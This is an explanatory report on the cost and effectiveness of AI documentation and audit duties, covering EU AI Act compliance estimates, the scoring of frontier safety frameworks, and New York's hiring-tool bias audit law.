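In December 2025, just before South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect, a survey by the industry group Startup Alliance found that 98% of AI start-ups were not ready to comply with the law. This is weak evidence about risk-management plans, since many start-ups don't offer high-impact systems and so don't need such plans.

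Researchers can grade the safety frameworks of companies that build the most powerful models because the frameworks are public. In *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), Stelling and colleagues scored twelve of them on 65 criteria drawn from risk management in other dangerous industries, and the scores ranged from 8% to 35%. Nearly all the companies failed to set a numerical risk tolerance, the same item that S. 3312 let deployers withhold. A company that combined the best practice from each framework would have scored 52%, so much of the shortfall came from omitting things that at least one competitor already did. The scores measure only the documents, and a company may be more or less careful than its framework suggests.

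### What the documentation costs

The best-known official estimates come from the European Commission's 2021 impact assessment for the AI Act, which assumed that an average high-risk system costs €170,000 to develop. Compliance would cost the provider about €6,000 to €7,000, and checking conformity would cost another €3,000 to €7,500. Human oversight would cost the deployer €5,000 to €8,000 a year.

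A study that the Commission had commissioned gave a higher figure, €29,277, for a company that had to do all the work from the beginning:

| Requirement | Estimated cost |
|---|---|
| Training data | €2,763 |
| Documents and record-keeping | €4,390 |
| Information for users | €3,627 |
| Human oversight | €7,764 |
| Accuracy and robustness | €10,733 |

The Commission's lower figure presumably reflects how much of this careful companies already do. By either estimate, writing and keeping the records is one of the cheaper parts, and testing and supervision cost more.

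The study assumed labour costs of €32 an hour. At that rate, the résumé model's human reviewer, who works 217 hours a year, would cost about €6,900 annually, within the Commission's range for oversight. But the 500 hours recruiters need to label 3,000 test applications would cost €16,000, well above the estimate for accuracy and robustness, and the vendor needs new cases after every failed test. The official figures therefore look plausible for a modest test but too low for one that can verify a limit of 1 in 1,000. They also predate the final text of the act and the spread of large language models.

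A quality management system costs much more. The study estimated €193,000 to €330,000 for a company that has none, plus about €71,400 a year to maintain it. A vendor with 200 customers could recover €330,000 by charging each of them €1,650, while a vendor with two customers would have to charge each €165,000. This is the strongest version of the complaint that regulation burdens small companies most, which the Congressional Research Service also reports. The July 2026 amendments reduce some of that burden, but a fixed cost still doesn't fall in proportion to a vendor's sales.

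None of these figures includes the losses caused by not having the documentation, some of which fall on applicants who miss out on jobs they should have been interviewed for.

### Paper in place of safety

Critics of documentation duties argue that companies will write documents instead of making their systems safer. A limited number of people at each company understand its model, and describing faults leaves them less time to fix them. Lengthy documentation may also reassure customers and officials who never test the model themselves.

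In New York, a bias audit based on random scores can look official while giving applicants no information about the tool. One vendor claimed that its audit had ensured that no biases influenced its screening features, but as far as Gerchick and colleagues could tell, the public version didn't report how many applicants were in each group.

The problem is older than AI. The sociologist Lauren Edelman found that many American employers responded to civil rights law by creating equal-opportunity offices and written policies that did not necessarily change whom they hired or promoted. Judges then began to treat the existence of such policies as evidence that an employer had obeyed the law. If courts treated AI documentation the same way, documentation that merely looked good could make it harder for a rejected applicant to win a lawsuit.

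Defenders reply that written limits and test records make later enforcement and lawsuits possible. Suppose the employer had deployed version 4.0 without any human review. A rejected applicant's lawyer who obtained the signed limit of 1 in 1,000 and the test result of 1 in 500 could show that the company knew its model had failed. Without those documents, the lawyer would have to reconstruct the model's error rate from thousands of old applications, if the employer still had them. This argument is persuasive for specific records but much weaker for policy statements.

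An employer that publishes a bad impact ratio under Local Law 144 gives evidence to anyone who wants to sue it for discrimination. *Null Compliance* puts the maximum fine for not publishing at $547,500 a year, based on one violation a day, and notes that a discrimination case can cost far more. A lawyer might reasonably conclude that not publishing is cheaper. DLA Piper suggests that employers consider having outside counsel review their audits under legal privilege, which can keep communications with lawyers out of court. That may help a company find and fix faults, but it may also keep the most candid assessment from regulators and applicants.

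Legislators could exempt companies from liability for faults that a required test reveals, if they fix them promptly. This would encourage honest testing but could deny compensation to people the model had already harmed. It would be better to start by making the test compulsory and requiring companies to register that it took place, so that they can't skip it or hide the result. Legislators could then limit the exemption to faults that a company finds itself and corrects within a fixed period.

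There is some evidence that the duties change behaviour. The Department of Veterans Affairs withdrew or retired four AI uses around the deadline, and one employer told Wright and colleagues that it had stopped using automated tools for jobs in New York City because of the law. Neither example proves that anyone was better off. The employer's recruiters may be more or less fair than the tool, and the law doesn't require anyone to audit them.

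The evidence shows that a duty to publish fails when companies decide for themselves whether it applies and nobody checks. It can't show whether documentation reduces wrongful rejections, because that would require error rates from before and after a law took effect, or from similar employers with and without the duty. *Null Compliance* concludes that Local Law 144 makes this impossible to determine in New York, because nobody knows which employers use the tools.

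A European authority could still measure the error rates of a sample of hiring models before December 2027 and again two years later. It could also choose at random which vendors to inspect first, as the researchers in Gujarat did when assigning their auditors, and then compare how many qualified applicants each group's models reject.
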